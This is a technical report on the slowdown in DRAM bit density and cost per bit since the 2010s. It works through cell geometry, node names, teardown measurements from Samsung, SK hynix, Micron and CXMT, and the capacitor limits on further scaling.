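# The slowdown in DRAM bit density and cost per bit since the 2010s

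## How cell size, bit density and cost per bit are connected

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of nearly every computer, phone and AI accelerator (a processor built to train and run AI models). It holds the data a processor is using and loses them when the power goes off. For decades manufacturers fitted more bits onto each square millimetre of silicon and sold each bit for less. Since about 2010 both gains have slowed. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) estimate in *The Memory Wall* that density used to double every 18 months but has recently taken ten years to double. Other estimates differ, partly because people use the same term for different measurements.

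Smaller memory cells allow more bits to fit on each square millimetre of a chip, which lowers the cost per bit if the cost of making each square millimetre stays the same. DRAM prices follow costs only loosely.

### The memory cell and the circuits around it

A DRAM cell stores one bit. It consists of a capacitor, which holds a small electric charge or none, and a transistor, which works as a switch between the capacitor and the rest of the chip. Robert Dennard of IBM described the design in 1967, and every commercial type of DRAM still uses it.

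The cells sit in a grid. A wire called a wordline runs along each row and controls that row's transistors, and a wire called a bitline runs along each column and carries charge in and out. To read a row, the chip raises the voltage on its wordline, which turns on the transistors and lets each capacitor share its charge with its bitline. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline compares its voltage with that of an idle neighbouring bitline and amplifies the difference to a full 0 or 1, which also restores the charge in the cell. The memory is called dynamic because its capacitors leak, so the chip has to refresh every row this way, as often as every 32 milliseconds or so.

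The signal is faint. Patel and colleagues give the capacitor a capacitance of 6 to 7 femtofarads (10⁻¹⁵ farads), enough for about 40,000 electrons, against more than 30 femtofarads for the bitline. The tutorial by Woo, Elsasser and Song (2025), in *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands*, has the formula for the voltage change that reaches the amplifier:

ΔV = (V_cell − V_bitline) ÷ (1 + C_bitline ÷ C_cell)

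If the cell is at 1.1 volts, the bitline rests at half that and the capacitance ratio is 5, the bitline's voltage changes by about 0.09 volts when the cell is read. Random mismatches inside the amplifier amount to a few hundredths of a volt, so designers can't let the cell's capacitance fall much as the cell shrinks. The number of cells on one bitline is also limited, because a longer bitline has a larger capacitance.

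Shorter bitlines increase chip area because fewer cells share each sense amplifier, which takes up around a hundred times the area of a cell according to *Simple DRAM and Virtual Memory Abstractions to Enable Highly Efficient Memory Systems* (2016). Designers divide the array into blocks, called mats, of somewhat over 1,000 wordlines by 1,000 bitlines, with amplifiers and wordline drivers along the edges. Larger mats need less of this circuitry per cell but weaken the signal. Decoders, data paths and contact pads also take up space. Manufacturers do not publish the layouts of their sense amplifiers, so *HiFi-DRAM* used images of six dissected commercial chips to determine them, and found that some transistor dimensions in the models academics had been using were wrong by a factor of up to nine.

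### From cell size to bit density

Engineers express the area of a cell in terms of the feature size, F, which is half the repeat distance (the half-pitch) of the finest lines in the array. A line and the gap beside it take up 2F, so in a single layer of cells placed where two sets of lines cross, each cell needs at least 2F × 2F, or 4F². Today's cells take up 2F × 3F, or 6F². An (2024) explains in *Enhancing Generative AI with 3D DRAM and Advanced Memory Architectures* that bitlines need a pitch of 3F because the bitline and capacitor contacts lie in the same plane and would otherwise interfere with each other.

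The first 6F² cells came out in 2007, replacing an 8F² layout, and the leading manufacturers have stayed with them since. *First Demonstration of Flip DRAM from Process, Architecture to System* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) still describes 4F² as the next step on the roadmap. A 4F² cell stands the transistor upright, with the bitline at one end and the capacitor at the other. At the same F, the change would cut cell area by a third and fit 50% more cells into the same space. Patel and colleagues give a 30% increase in density, but that figure looks like the reduction in cell area rather than the increase in the number of cells. Other claims about a "30% shrink" may confuse the two as well.

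Cells cover only part of a chip. Array efficiency is the share they do cover. Woo and colleagues put it at about 50%. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), part of the semiconductor industry's joint forecast at the time, assumed 63% for chips in volume production. Bit density counts the bits per unit area of the whole chip, supporting circuits included, so:

bit density = array efficiency ÷ cell size

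A chip that the American manufacturer Micron began shipping at the end of 2020 will do as an example. TechInsights, a laboratory that opens and measures commercial chips, gave the figures in Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM*: a cell of 1,672 square nanometres (0.001672 µm²) and a chip of 25.41 mm² holding 8 gigabits. If cells covered everything, a square millimetre would hold 598 million of them, or 0.598 Gb. The chip actually holds 8 ÷ 25.41 = 0.315 Gb/mm², which makes the array efficiency about 53%. (Strictly, an 8-gigabit chip has 2³³ bits, or 8.59 billion. Counting them all gives 0.338 Gb/mm² and 57%. TechInsights used the round figure.)

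Density can rise through smaller cells or higher array efficiency. Choe (2017), an analyst at TechInsights, measured cells 21.2% smaller and density 32.8% higher in Samsung's 18 nm process than in its 20 nm process. The smaller cells account for a 27% gain (1 ÷ 0.788), and higher array efficiency accounts for the remaining 5% or so. Micron once shrank an existing chip by reworking only the supporting circuits, without changing the size of the cells. But array efficiency cannot exceed 100%, so manufacturers cannot keep gaining 5% from it for decades, and sustained growth in density has to come from the cells.

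DRAM comes in several families. DDR chips usually sit on replaceable modules and form the main memory of servers and PCs. LPDDR uses less power and goes into phones, laptops and some AI systems. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside an AI accelerator to move data faster, at a higher cost per bit. These families use similar cells but different supporting circuits, so chips from the same manufacturing process can differ in bit density.

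### Node names

A node is one generation of the manufacturing process. In the ITRS definition, a new node shrank F to about 0.7 of its previous value, which halved the area of a cell. Nodes were named after their half-pitch, such as 130 nm, 90 nm and 65 nm. Below 20 nm, DRAM manufacturers stopped giving exact lengths and named the nodes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. Micron writes the last three as 1α, 1β and 1γ. It says the name usually reflects the half-pitch of the active area, the silicon that contains the transistors. That half-pitch is between 10 and 19 nm and shrinks with each node, but no letter stands for a specific length. The 1c node was in high-volume production in 2025, when SemiAnalysis expected 1d to follow within one to two years and to be the last 6F² node.

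One common list, which Hertz (2021) repeats, nevertheless gives the letters lengths of 19–17 nm for 1x, 16–14 nm for 1y and 13–11 nm for 1z. Teardowns, in which laboratories open and measure chips, contradict most of it. Samsung's first chip of the series measured 18 nm, which fits the list. But in 2019 Choe reported a 17 nm design rule for the chips then in production, including 1y, with 16 nm to follow. The Micron chip described above, a generation later than 1z, measured 14.4 nm, which is in the list's range for 1y.

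Even a carefully measured half-pitch may not be the F in the 6F² formula. With F at 14.4 nm, the formula gives a cell area of 1,244 nm², a quarter less than the 1,672 nm² that TechInsights found. The actual area implies an F of 16.7 nm. The two values differ because the active areas repeat at a tighter pitch than the wordlines and bitlines, as Choe points out in *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond*, so a chip has more than one half-pitch. The same problem arose before node names used letters. Semiconductor Digest described a Samsung chip whose wordlines and bitlines both repeated about every 96 nm. Its half-pitch was therefore 48 nm, the same as the previous generation's, yet its cell was plainly smaller. Solving 6F² for the cell area of 0.0092 µm² gave 39 nm, and the article said the chip could also be called a 32 nm chip.

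Node names give the order of DRAM generations, but quantitative comparisons require measured cell area or density.

### From bit density to cost per bit

Manufacturers make chips by the hundred on round silicon wafers 300 mm across. What it costs to process a wafer depends mainly on the steps it goes through and very little on how many bits it ends up holding. So:

cost per bit = wafer cost ÷ (usable wafer area × bit density × yield)

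Yield is the share of chips that work. According to Micron, making a modern chip takes more than a thousand process and measurement steps, and manufacturers cannot fix a defect once later layers cover it. As a rough illustration, if each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in 10,000, about 90% of the chips would survive, compared with only 37% if each step ruined one in 1,000. Designers also include spare rows and columns to replace faulty ones, so ITRS counts a chip's bits after repair. Like array efficiency, yield is a limited source of progress because it cannot exceed 100%. A manufacturer already at 90% can increase its output of working chips by at most 11%.

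The denominator of the formula is the number of bits per wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². If 95% of that area is usable and 90% of the chips work, a density of 0.315 Gb/mm² gives about 19,000 gigabits, or 2,400 gigabytes, per wafer.

Cost per bit is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of bits on it, so a new node makes bits cheaper only if bits per wafer grow faster than wafer cost. Micron reports over 30% more bits per wafer for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip on 1γ than for its counterpart on 1β. If the gain were exactly 30% and wafers cost the same as before, each bit would be 23% cheaper to make. If the new wafers cost 10% more, the saving would fall to 15%, and if they cost 30% more, it would disappear. According to *The Future of Memory* (2025), newer DRAM nodes in general still make the cell smaller but no longer make it cheaper.

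The formula covers costs only up to the finished wafer. It excludes testing and packaging, which ITRS included in its definition of cost per bit. These costs matter a good deal for HBM, where packaging involves stacking and connecting many chips.

### Price is not cost

Cost per bit is what the manufacturer spends, as distinct from the price per gigabyte that a buyer pays. Price depends on the buyer: large customers agree contract prices in advance, traders deal day to day at spot prices, and individuals pay retail. Manufacturers seldom disclose their costs, so outsiders often infer them from prices. ITRS subtracted an assumed gross margin of about 35% from the average selling price, so memory selling at $3.00 per gigabyte would have cost $1.95 per gigabyte to make.

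Estimating cost from price by assuming a fixed margin may work over a long period, if margins average out, but it can be badly wrong over a few years. Patel and colleagues report that 16-gigabit chips sold for around $3 per gigabyte when new, rose to nearly $5, and then fell back to the $3 range. At a fixed 35% margin, the production cost would have risen by almost two-thirds and then fallen again, for a chip of the same capacity. It is far more likely that the margin changed. DRAM is a commodity whose price soars in shortages and can fall below cost in gluts, so a price trend is a reliable guide to cost only if it spans several such cycles.

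### Converting between rates

Some sources describe progress as a yearly percentage, others as a doubling time, others as the time for a tenfold change. For a yearly growth rate r (0.20 for 20%), with ln the natural logarithm:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r)

time for a tenfold change = ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + r) = 3.32 × doubling time

When a quantity is falling, r is negative, and the same formulas give the time to halve or to fall to a tenth if the minus sign is dropped from the answer. A quantity that doubles in T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year, and one that rises tenfold in T years grows by a factor of 10^(1/T) each year.

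ITRS gave the historical fall in cost per bit as 29% a year, which halves the cost about every two years (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Patel and colleagues give the old pace of density growth as a doubling every 18 months, which is 59% a year (2^(1/1.5) = 1.59), or roughly a hundredfold per decade. They also describe the price of DRAM as falling tenfold over the ten years to 2024, a decline of about 21% a year (10^(−1/10) = 0.79).

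| Trend | Yearly change | Time to double or halve | Time for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, old pace (Patel and colleagues) | +59% | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| Density, recent pace (Patel and colleagues) | +7% | 10 years | 33 years |
| Cost per bit, historical (ITRS) | −29% | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| Price, ten years to 2024 (Patel and colleagues) | −21% | 3 years | 10 years |

If wafer cost and yield stay constant, bits per dollar rise by the same percentage as density, but cost per bit falls by a smaller percentage. Density growth of 41% a year lowers cost per bit by 29% a year, and growth of 7% lowers it by about 6.5%.

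## Measured density from the 1x node to the 1c node

Most public measurements of bit density come from teardowns by TechInsights. Its analyst Choe gave densities for the 1x and 1y nodes in 2019, and Semiconductor Engineering published TechInsights' results for 1z and for Micron's 1α. Choe's *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology* compares the first DDR5 chips. Choe's *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (2025) covers the 1b chips of the three leading manufacturers (Samsung, SK hynix and Micron) and three generations from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the largest Chinese DRAM manufacturer. TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics* gives a chip area of 52.61 mm² for SK hynix's 1a node.

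The remaining densities come from *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), a review of a chip-design conference. Three of them are for GDDR7, the DRAM family for graphics cards, and the manufacturers presented those three themselves.

| Node | Maker | Product | Date | Cell size (µm²) | F (nm) | Bit density (Gb/mm²) | Array efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | Samsung | LPDDR4X | by 2019 | – | 18 | 0.189 | – |
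| 1x | SK hynix | LPDDR4 | by 2019 | – | – | 0.191 | – |
| 1x | Micron | DDR4 | by 2019 | – | – | 0.167 | – |
| 1y | Samsung | LPDDR4X | 2019 | 0.0023 | 17 | 0.237 | 59% |
| 1y | Micron | DDR4 | 2019 | 0.0024 | 17 | 0.205 | 53% |
| 1y | Samsung | DDR5 | 2021 | 0.0023 | 17 | 0.217 | 54% |
| 1y | SK hynix | DDR5 | 2021 | 0.0022 | 17 | 0.213 | 50% |
| 1z | Samsung | DDR4 | by 2021 | 0.0020 | 16 | 0.299 | 64% |
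| 1z | SK hynix | DDR4 | by 2021 | 0.0020 | 16 | 0.296 | 64% |
| 1z | Micron | DDR4 | by 2021 | 0.0020 | 15.9 | 0.247 | 53% |
| 1z | Micron | DDR5 | 2021 | 0.0020 | 15.9 | 0.241 | 52% |
| 1z | Samsung | GDDR7 | 2024 | – | – | 0.192 | – |
| 1α | Micron | DDR4 | late 2020 | 0.00167 | 14.4 | 0.315 | 57% |
| 1a | Samsung | LPDDR5X | late 2021 | – | – | 0.341 | – |
| 1a | SK hynix | DDR5 | after 2021 | – | – | 0.304 | – |
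| 1β | Micron | LPDDR5 | late 2022 | 0.00133 | 13.1 | 0.435 | 62% |
| 1b | Samsung | LPDDR5X | 2024 | 0.00123 | 12.5 | 0.436 | 58% |
| 1b | SK hynix | DDR5 | by 2025 | 0.00125 | 12.6 | 0.421 | 57% |
| 1b | Samsung | GDDR7 | 2025 | – | – | 0.309 | – |
| 1c | SK hynix | GDDR7 | 2026 | – | – | 0.412 | – |
| G1 | CXMT | DDR4 | – | 0.0044 | 23.8 | 0.101 | 48% |
| G3 | CXMT | LPDDR4X | – | 0.0025 | 18.0 | 0.179 | 48% |
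| G4 | CXMT | DDR5 | about 2024 | 0.0020 | 16.0 | 0.239 | 51% |

Dates are for the product listed, and the node often started earlier with another product. A date with "by" is the date of a teardown, and the GDDR7 dates are those of the conference papers. The 1x densities for Samsung and Micron are calculated from the gains Choe gave for 1y. TechInsights found the same cell size at all three manufacturers at 1z, so Micron's 0.0020 µm² is also used for the other two.

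### Units and feature sizes

Choe's 2025 table lists Samsung's 1b chip at 446.67 megabits per mm² and Micron's at 435.0, although both hold 16 gigabits and their areas are almost the same (36.68 and 36.78 mm²). The densities differ mainly because the table counts 1,024 megabits to the gigabit for Samsung and SK hynix but 1,000 for Micron. Dividing 16 gigabits by each chip's area gives 0.436 gigabits per mm² for Samsung, 0.435 for Micron and 0.421 for SK hynix, which reduces Samsung's lead over Micron from nearly 3% to about 0.3%. The Finnish site ETN also gives 0.436 for the Samsung chip.

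Ahmad and colleagues use 0.447 for the same chip, but their figure for a newer Samsung chip uses the other count. Their 0.341 for Samsung's 1a could be based on either count, so the gain from 1a to 1b is between 28% and 31%.

Feature size (F) is a good guide to how much cells have shrunk from one node to the next, but not to their actual area. A cell's area is the wordline pitch times the bitline pitch, which is 32.6 × 37.6 = 1,226 nm², or 0.00123 µm², for Samsung's 1b. TechInsights' F of 12.5 nm is a third of the bitline pitch, as it should be if bitlines repeat every 3F. But the wordlines repeat every 2.6F, not every 2F, so the cell takes up about 7.8F² rather than 6F². Cells in all the other chips for which Choe lists pitches take up between 7.7F² and 7.9F².

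### Gain per node and per year

Samsung's 1b process reaches 0.436 Gb/mm² in LPDDR5X phone memory but only 0.309 Gb/mm² in GDDR7 graphics memory, which needs much more circuitry around the cells to reach its data rates. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that GDDR7 generally has around 70% of the density of LPDDR5X. Comparing Samsung's 1b phone chip with SK hynix's 1c graphics chip would therefore make density appear to fall from 1b to 1c.

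Within a single family, the gains look like this:

- Samsung's LPDDR chips gained 25% from 1x to 1y, 44% over the two nodes from 1y to 1a (20% each), and 28–31% from 1a to 1b.
- SK hynix's DDR5 chips gained 43% over the two nodes from 1y to 1a (again 20% each) and 39% from 1a to 1b.
- Micron's DDR4 chips gained 23% from 1x to 1y, 20% from 1y to 1z and 28% from 1z to 1α.

Yearly rates are less certain because the dates are uncertain. TrendForce reports that Samsung unveiled its first 14 nm LPDDR5X (the 1a generation) in late 2021 and started mass production of thin 12 nm LPDDR5X packages (1b) in August 2024. For SK hynix, the period could start in 2021, when its first DDR5 went into production, or in 2019, when AnandTech described a 16-gigabit SK hynix DDR5 chip of 76.22 mm², practically the size of the one TechInsights later opened. Counting from 2019 gives the fairer rate because the design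 is older than its production date.

| Maker and family | Period | Total gain | Per node | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung LPDDR | 1y (2019) to 1b (2024) | 84% | 23% | about 12% |
| SK hynix DDR5 | 1y (2019 design) to 1b (by 2025) | 98% | 26% | at least 11% |
| Micron DDR4 | 1x to 1α | 89% | 24% | – |
| Micron, several families | 1α (late 2020) to 1γ (2025) | 63–80% | 28–34% | about 12–15% |

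The last row depends on Micron's own figure for 1γ. The lower end of that row's range counts only the reduction in cell size between 1α and 1β, because the density figures for those two nodes come from different DRAM families.

Under the old ITRS definition, one node halved the area of a cell. Doubling density now takes about three nodes, or five to seven years at 11–15% growth a year. This is slower than in earlier decades but faster than the ten-year doubling that Patel, Koch and Tanj estimated.

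The density gain per node was smallest between 1y and 1a, but the step to 1b was larger. TechInsights tracks this gain through the ratio of each node's F to the previous node's. A ratio of 0.87 makes room for 32% more cells, and a ratio of 0.92 for 18% more. Micron's ratio stayed at 0.87 for years, rose to 0.92 at 1z, and was 0.90 at 1α. In its 1α analysis, TechInsights expected ratios of 0.90 to 0.92 through 1c, and Micron's 1β fell within that range at 0.91.

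Manufacturers are also slow to launch new nodes. Micron's *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM* (2025) dates the launch of 1α to early 2021, 1β to November 2022 and 1γ to 2025.

Density can also rise substantially without a change in the nominal node. The AnandTech article gives 76 mm² for an 8-gigabit SK hynix chip from the company's first 21 nm process and 53.6 mm² for a similar chip from its second. Density therefore rose 42%, from 0.105 to 0.149 Gb/mm², which is more than any manufacturer has since achieved with a single lettered node in the table.

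### How much of the gain came from smaller cells

Multiplying bit density by cell size gives array efficiency. With 1.074 billion bits to the gigabit, the calculation for Samsung's 1y LPDDR4X chip is:

0.237 × 1.074 = 0.2545 billion cells per mm²

0.2545 billion × 0.0023 µm² = 585,000 µm², or 59% of a square millimetre

The same calculation for Samsung's 1b LPDDR5X chip gives 0.468 billion cells per square millimetre, each 0.00123 µm², so cells fill 58% of the area. If a gigabit is counted as one billion bits, both shares are about 55%. Array efficiency hardly changed in five years, but the cells shrank enough that 87% more fit in the same area, which accounts for all of the 84% gain in density.

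At the 1z node, all three manufacturers had the same cell size, but Samsung's DDR4 chip was 21% denser than Micron's because the circuits around its cells took up less of the chip. Its array efficiency was 64%, against 53% for Micron's. Some of Micron's later progress came from narrowing this gap. Its density rose 28% from 1z to 1α, with gains of about 20% from smaller cells and about 7% from higher array efficiency compounding. Micron's 1α chip was still only 5% denser than Samsung's 1z chip, although its cells were a sixth smaller.

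DDR5, by contrast, lowered bit density. The new standard doubled the amount of data a chip fetches at a time, divided the cells into more independent banks, and added on-chip error correction, whose check bits occupy cells without counting towards capacity. Choe thought the first designs immature, and all three manufacturers built them on older nodes than their best. Their array efficiency was only 50–54%. Samsung's 1y DDR5 chip was 8% less dense than its 1y LPDDR4X chip, although their cells were the same size, and 27% less dense than its 1z DDR4 chip. Density in the newest chips for PCs and servers therefore fell in 2021, even as cells continued to shrink.

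The effect then reversed. SK hynix's DDR5 chips rose from 50% at 1y to 57% at 1b. Without that improvement, the company's density gain over the three nodes would have been 76% (21% per node) instead of 98%.

Density also depends somewhat on chip capacity. Micron's 32-gigabit DDR5 chip uses the same 1β node as its 16-gigabit predecessor, and TechInsights' *Revolutionary 32 Gb DRAM Chip* found only a slight increase in density.

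Array efficiency is also a useful check on published figures. In a 2019 article, Choe gives a density of 0.332 Gb/mm² for a 16-gigabit Samsung graphics chip on the 1x node and calls it the highest of any DRAM so far. At that density, the cells would have to cover 82% of the chip even if they were as small as those of the 1y node, and graphics chips normally have a lot of supporting circuitry. Micron's graphics chip in the same article, one node older, has a density of 0.093 Gb/mm². The Samsung figure is almost certainly a mistake, and a trend line starting from it would show no progress in graphics memory up to Samsung's 1b node.

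### Announced gains and the 1c node

Manufacturers announce a percentage with each new node, sometimes for density and sometimes for bits per wafer.

| Step | Announced or estimated gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Micron, 1z to 1α | 40% in density, later 28% | 28%, both DDR4 |
| Micron, 1α to 1β | 35% in density | 38%, DDR4 to LPDDR5; 26% from cells alone |
| Micron, 1β to 1γ | over 30% in bits per wafer | no public measurement |
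| Samsung, 1a to 1c | about 70% in bits per wafer (outside estimate) | 28–31% for the first of the two nodes |

Micron said that about 10 points of the 40% it announced for 1α came from more efficient design. The teardown compared whole chips, so its 28% already includes any gain from design. Micron's 2025 brief on 1γ also gives 28% for 1α, so 28% is the better figure. Perhaps the 40% applied to a different pair of products.

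The 35% density gain for 1β reported in Tom's Hardware's *Micron Unveils 1β (1-beta) DRAM Process Node, LPDDR5X-8500 Memory* looks better supported, since the measured gain is slightly larger. But the measurement compares a DDR4 chip with an LPDDR5 chip that has an unusually high array efficiency of 62%, and the smaller cells alone would raise density by only 26%. A like-for-like comparison might well show a gain below 35%.

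For 1γ, Micron compared two 16-gigabit DDR5 chips, so at least the products match. If its 1β DDR5 chip was about as dense as SK hynix's (0.421 Gb/mm²) and yields were equal, a 30% gain would put 1γ at roughly 0.55 Gb/mm². TechInsights has analyzed chips from this generation, but it shares the measurements only with its customers. Its *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM* covers Micron's chip, and its *Quick Look at SK hynix D1c DRAM Node* (2026) compares that chip with SK hynix's.

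The best public figure for 1c density is 0.412 Gb/mm², from SK hynix's GDDR7. This is 33% above Samsung's 1b GDDR7, though the comparison is between different manufacturers. If Samsung's GDDR7 chips use the ordinary cells of their nodes, the cells cover 41% of the chip at both 1z and 1b. Assuming the same share for SK hynix, its 1c cell would measure roughly 0.00093 µm², a quarter less than at 1b, and F would be just under 11 nm. ETN gives a similar expectation for Samsung's 1c. If cells of that size covered 58% of a phone chip, its density would be about 0.58 Gb/mm².

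Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Memory Mania*, estimate that a Samsung 1c wafer yields about 70% more bits than a 1a wafer, or about 30% more per node over two nodes. Applying the 70% gain to the density of Samsung's 1a LPDDR5X gives 0.58, the same as the GDDR7 comparison. The agreement is encouraging, but the two figures are not independent, because both come from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

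Actual 1c products may well be less dense. Ahmad and colleagues estimate a density of 0.59 for SK hynix's 1c chip for LPDDR6, the next memory standard for phones. But Samsung's LPDDR6 chip has a density of only 0.360, and they believe Samsung made it on 1b, which would leave it 18% less dense than the company's LPDDR5X on the same node. LPDDR6 divides each chip into two sub-channels with their own control circuits, but these circuits take up only about 5% of the area. If SK hynix's chip loses the same 18%, its density would be closer to 0.48.

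The 70% also assumes equal yield, but a new node has lower yield than a mature one. Ahmad and colleagues put Samsung's 1c yield at around 50% in 2025. At that yield, a 1c wafer would have produced 6% fewer working bits than a wafer from a mature 1a process with an assumed yield of 90% (1.7 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.94). According to an industry report posted on SemiWiki, Samsung also made its 1c chip larger, which reduced its density somewhat but left more room for the vertical connections in HBM.

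New nodes take time to account for much of manufacturers' output. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, puts 1c at 13% of SK hynix's production in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 16% of Samsung's and 19% of Micron's. SK hynix expected its share to reach about 34% by the end of the year. Most new chips are therefore still made on 1b or older nodes.

### CXMT

CXMT is behind the three leaders but has moved quickly. TechInsights found its G4 process in a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip of 66.99 mm². The chip's density is 0.239 Gb/mm², close to the 0.241 Gb/mm² of Micron's first DDR5 chip, which used 1z. Both chips have cells of 0.0020 µm², and their feature sizes are 16.0 nm for CXMT and 15.9 nm for Micron. According to the analysis, which SemiWiki reproduces, the leaders began mass production of such chips in 2021, three years before CXMT. CXMT skipped the 17 nm (1y) generation and reached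 G4 despite American export restrictions on technology for DRAM of 18 nm and below.

CXMT's next process, G5, entered mass production in September 2026. *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production* (Zhang and Tao, 2026) gives the company's figure for the half-pitch of the active area as 11.95 nm. The pitches Choe measured for the leaders' 1b chips correspond to half-pitches of 11.7 nm for SK hynix, 11.75 nm for Samsung and 12.0 nm for Micron, so G5 belongs with 1b on this dimension. *CXMT closes in on DRAM leaders with G5 process breakthrough* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims capabilities comparable with the most advanced nodes in mass production. Those nodes are now 1c, so the active-area figure doesn't support the claim.

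CXMT also says that G5 yields at least 50% more chips per wafer than its previous process, counting faulty ones. Nordqvist (2026), in *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production*, adds that the comparison uses an 8-gigabit baseline. The two claims are consistent. G4's active half-pitch was 14.9 nm, and if every dimension of the cell shrank in the same proportion, 55% more cells would fit in the same area. The new cell would measure about 0.0013 µm², again within the range of 1b.

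Whole-chip density may lag a little. A chip exactly 50% denser than the G4 DDR5 chip would reach 0.36 Gb/mm², between SK hynix's 1a and 1b. CXMT's earlier chips had array efficiencies of only 48–51%, so better layouts could still increase its density. Because each new leading-edge node adds only 20–40%, a manufacturer that skips a node, as CXMT did, can close much of the gap in a few years.

### Why cells shrink slowly

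The main obstacle is the capacitor, whose capacitance can't fall much as the cell shrinks. Capacitance depends mostly on the area of the side walls, so a narrower capacitor has to be taller. If a cell's floor area falls by 20%, its capacitor becomes about 11% narrower and has to be about 12% taller, which raises the ratio of height to width by 25%. *Memory Mania* puts this ratio at close to 100:1 in current chips. CXMT gives 45:1 for G5, perhaps because it measures a different width. Such thin columns are hard to etch and keep upright, and better insulating materials can only partly make up for lost wall area. Closer bitlines also leave less width for each sense amplifier, and the amplifier's smaller transistors match each other less well while the signal leaves little room for error. Finer patterns need more processing steps or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, both of which are expensive.

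These limits slow scaling, but predictions that it would stop have been wrong so far. Choe wrote in 2019 that 14 nm would probably be the last node for the existing transistor and capacitor designs. By 2025 he had measured 12.5 nm in chips that kept the 6F² layout and a transistor with a buried wordline, though manufacturers had since changed parts of the cell. SK hynix, for example, had replaced its hollow cylindrical capacitor with a solid pillar that uses only the outer surface.

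Manufacturers disagree about the next step, the 4F² cell with an upright transistor. SK hynix's technology chief, Cha Seon Yong, said in June 2025 that scaling with current technology was becoming harder. TrendForce (2025) reports that the company will use 4F² cells and later 3D DRAM at 10 nm and below. Samsung presented a 16-gigabit 4F² chip in 2026 with sense amplifiers and wordline drivers underneath the cells. Ahmad and colleagues report that this cuts the area these circuits need from 17.0% to 2.7% of the chip, which alone would raise density by about 17%. Samsung did not give the chip's density, and the chip's upright transistors leak more charge.

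Micron has decided against 4F² DRAM after some two decades of work, concluding that the cells bring no meaningful density advantage and add cost and complexity, Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 (*Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM*). DIGITIMES gives the capacitor as the reason (*Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead*, 2026). The argument makes sense geometrically, because at the same F a 4F² cell leaves the capacitor a third less floor space, so its height-to-width ratio would have to rise by half. If manufacturers can't build such a capacitor, they have to make F larger, and once F is 22% larger, a 4F² cell takes up as much area as a 6F² cell at the original F.

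CXMT is preparing 4F² cells for commercial production. Ahmad and colleagues expect the first chips with these cells late in the decade, possibly in the generation after 1d.

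## Density growth compared with earlier decades, and why estimates differ

Manufacturers now double bit density about every five to seven years. Estimates of the slowdown range from hardly any since 1999 to a growth rate an order of magnitude below its peak. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing bit density with chip capacity, the number of bits on one chip. Older records usually give capacity, which depends on the chip's size as well as its density.

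### Chip capacity since 1970

Intel's 1103 held 1 kilobit in 1970. Mostek had a 4-kilobit chip in 1973 and a 16-kilobit chip in 1976, so capacity quadrupled every three years. Hitachi's engineers still gave this as the historical rate in *最近のDRAM技術* ("Recent DRAM Technology") in 1990, when most equipment used 1-megabit chips and the company was introducing 4-megabit ones. Fourfold growth in three years is 59% a year, or a doubling every 18 months.

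DRAM capacity growth has slowed twice since 1980, according to *Next-Generation DRAM Technology and Market Trends* (Bertolazzi, 2024), a presentation from the market research firm Yole. Capacity first quadrupled every three years, then doubled every two years (41% a year), and most recently doubled every four years (19% a year).

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give a slightly lower growth rate for the latest phase. They expect fourfold growth from the 8-gigabit chip of 2014 to take more than ten years, compared with three to six years previously. That would be less than 15% a year, down from between 26% and 59%. They discuss these figures under the heading of density, but the figures are for capacity.

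The ten-year figure is about right. Samsung presented a 32-gigabit DDR5 chip in February 2024, according to TechInsights' *ISSCC 2024*, and a conference paper often comes before volume production. HBM capacity per chip has grown at a similar pace. In Ma and Patterson's table of HBM generations, the largest chip in a stack goes from 1 gibibyte in 2016 to 4 gibibytes in 2026. Flash memory, by comparison, still doubles its capacity every three years.

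Estimates of growth in chip capacity depend on the years chosen, because capacity rises in jumps and then stays flat. In one survey of datasheets, the largest chips held 4 gigabits in 2010, 16 gigabits in 2018 and still 16 gigabits in 2021. Capacity therefore grew 19% a year from 2010 to 2018, but 13% a year from 2010 to 2021.

### The effect of chip area

Density can rise while capacity per chip stays the same. SK hynix's first 16-gigabit DDR5 chip measured about 76 mm². Its 1b successor, which Choe measured at 37.98 mm², also holds 16 gigabits. Density doubled between the two, but an estimate based on capacity per chip would show no growth.

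An old chip makes it possible to compare the two measures over a longer period. Hitachi brought out a 64-kilobit DRAM in 1980, and IEEJ, Japan's institute of electrical engineers, gives its area as 25.8 mm²:

65,536 bits ÷ 25.8 mm² = 2,540 bits per mm²

Samsung's 1b phone chip from 2024 has 16 gigabits on 36.68 mm², or 468 million bits per mm². Density therefore rose about 184,000-fold in 44 years, or 32% a year, while capacity rose 262,144-fold, or 33% a year. The two rates are almost equal because the first and last chips are similar in size. Capacity is therefore a good guide to density over the four decades, but a poor one over a single decade, because some chips sold in between measured 76 mm².

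Most of the increase in density came from finer features. The feature size (F) fell from 3 µm in Hitachi's process to 12.5 nm in Samsung's, a factor of 240, so F² fell by a factor of 57,600. The remaining factor of 3.2 came from more compact cells and circuits, which reduced the total chip area per bit from about 44F² in 1980 to about 14F² now. This split is approximate because the 3 µm may not be a half-pitch in the modern sense. Manufacturers have gained little more from compact cells and circuits since they adopted the 6F² cell in 2007.

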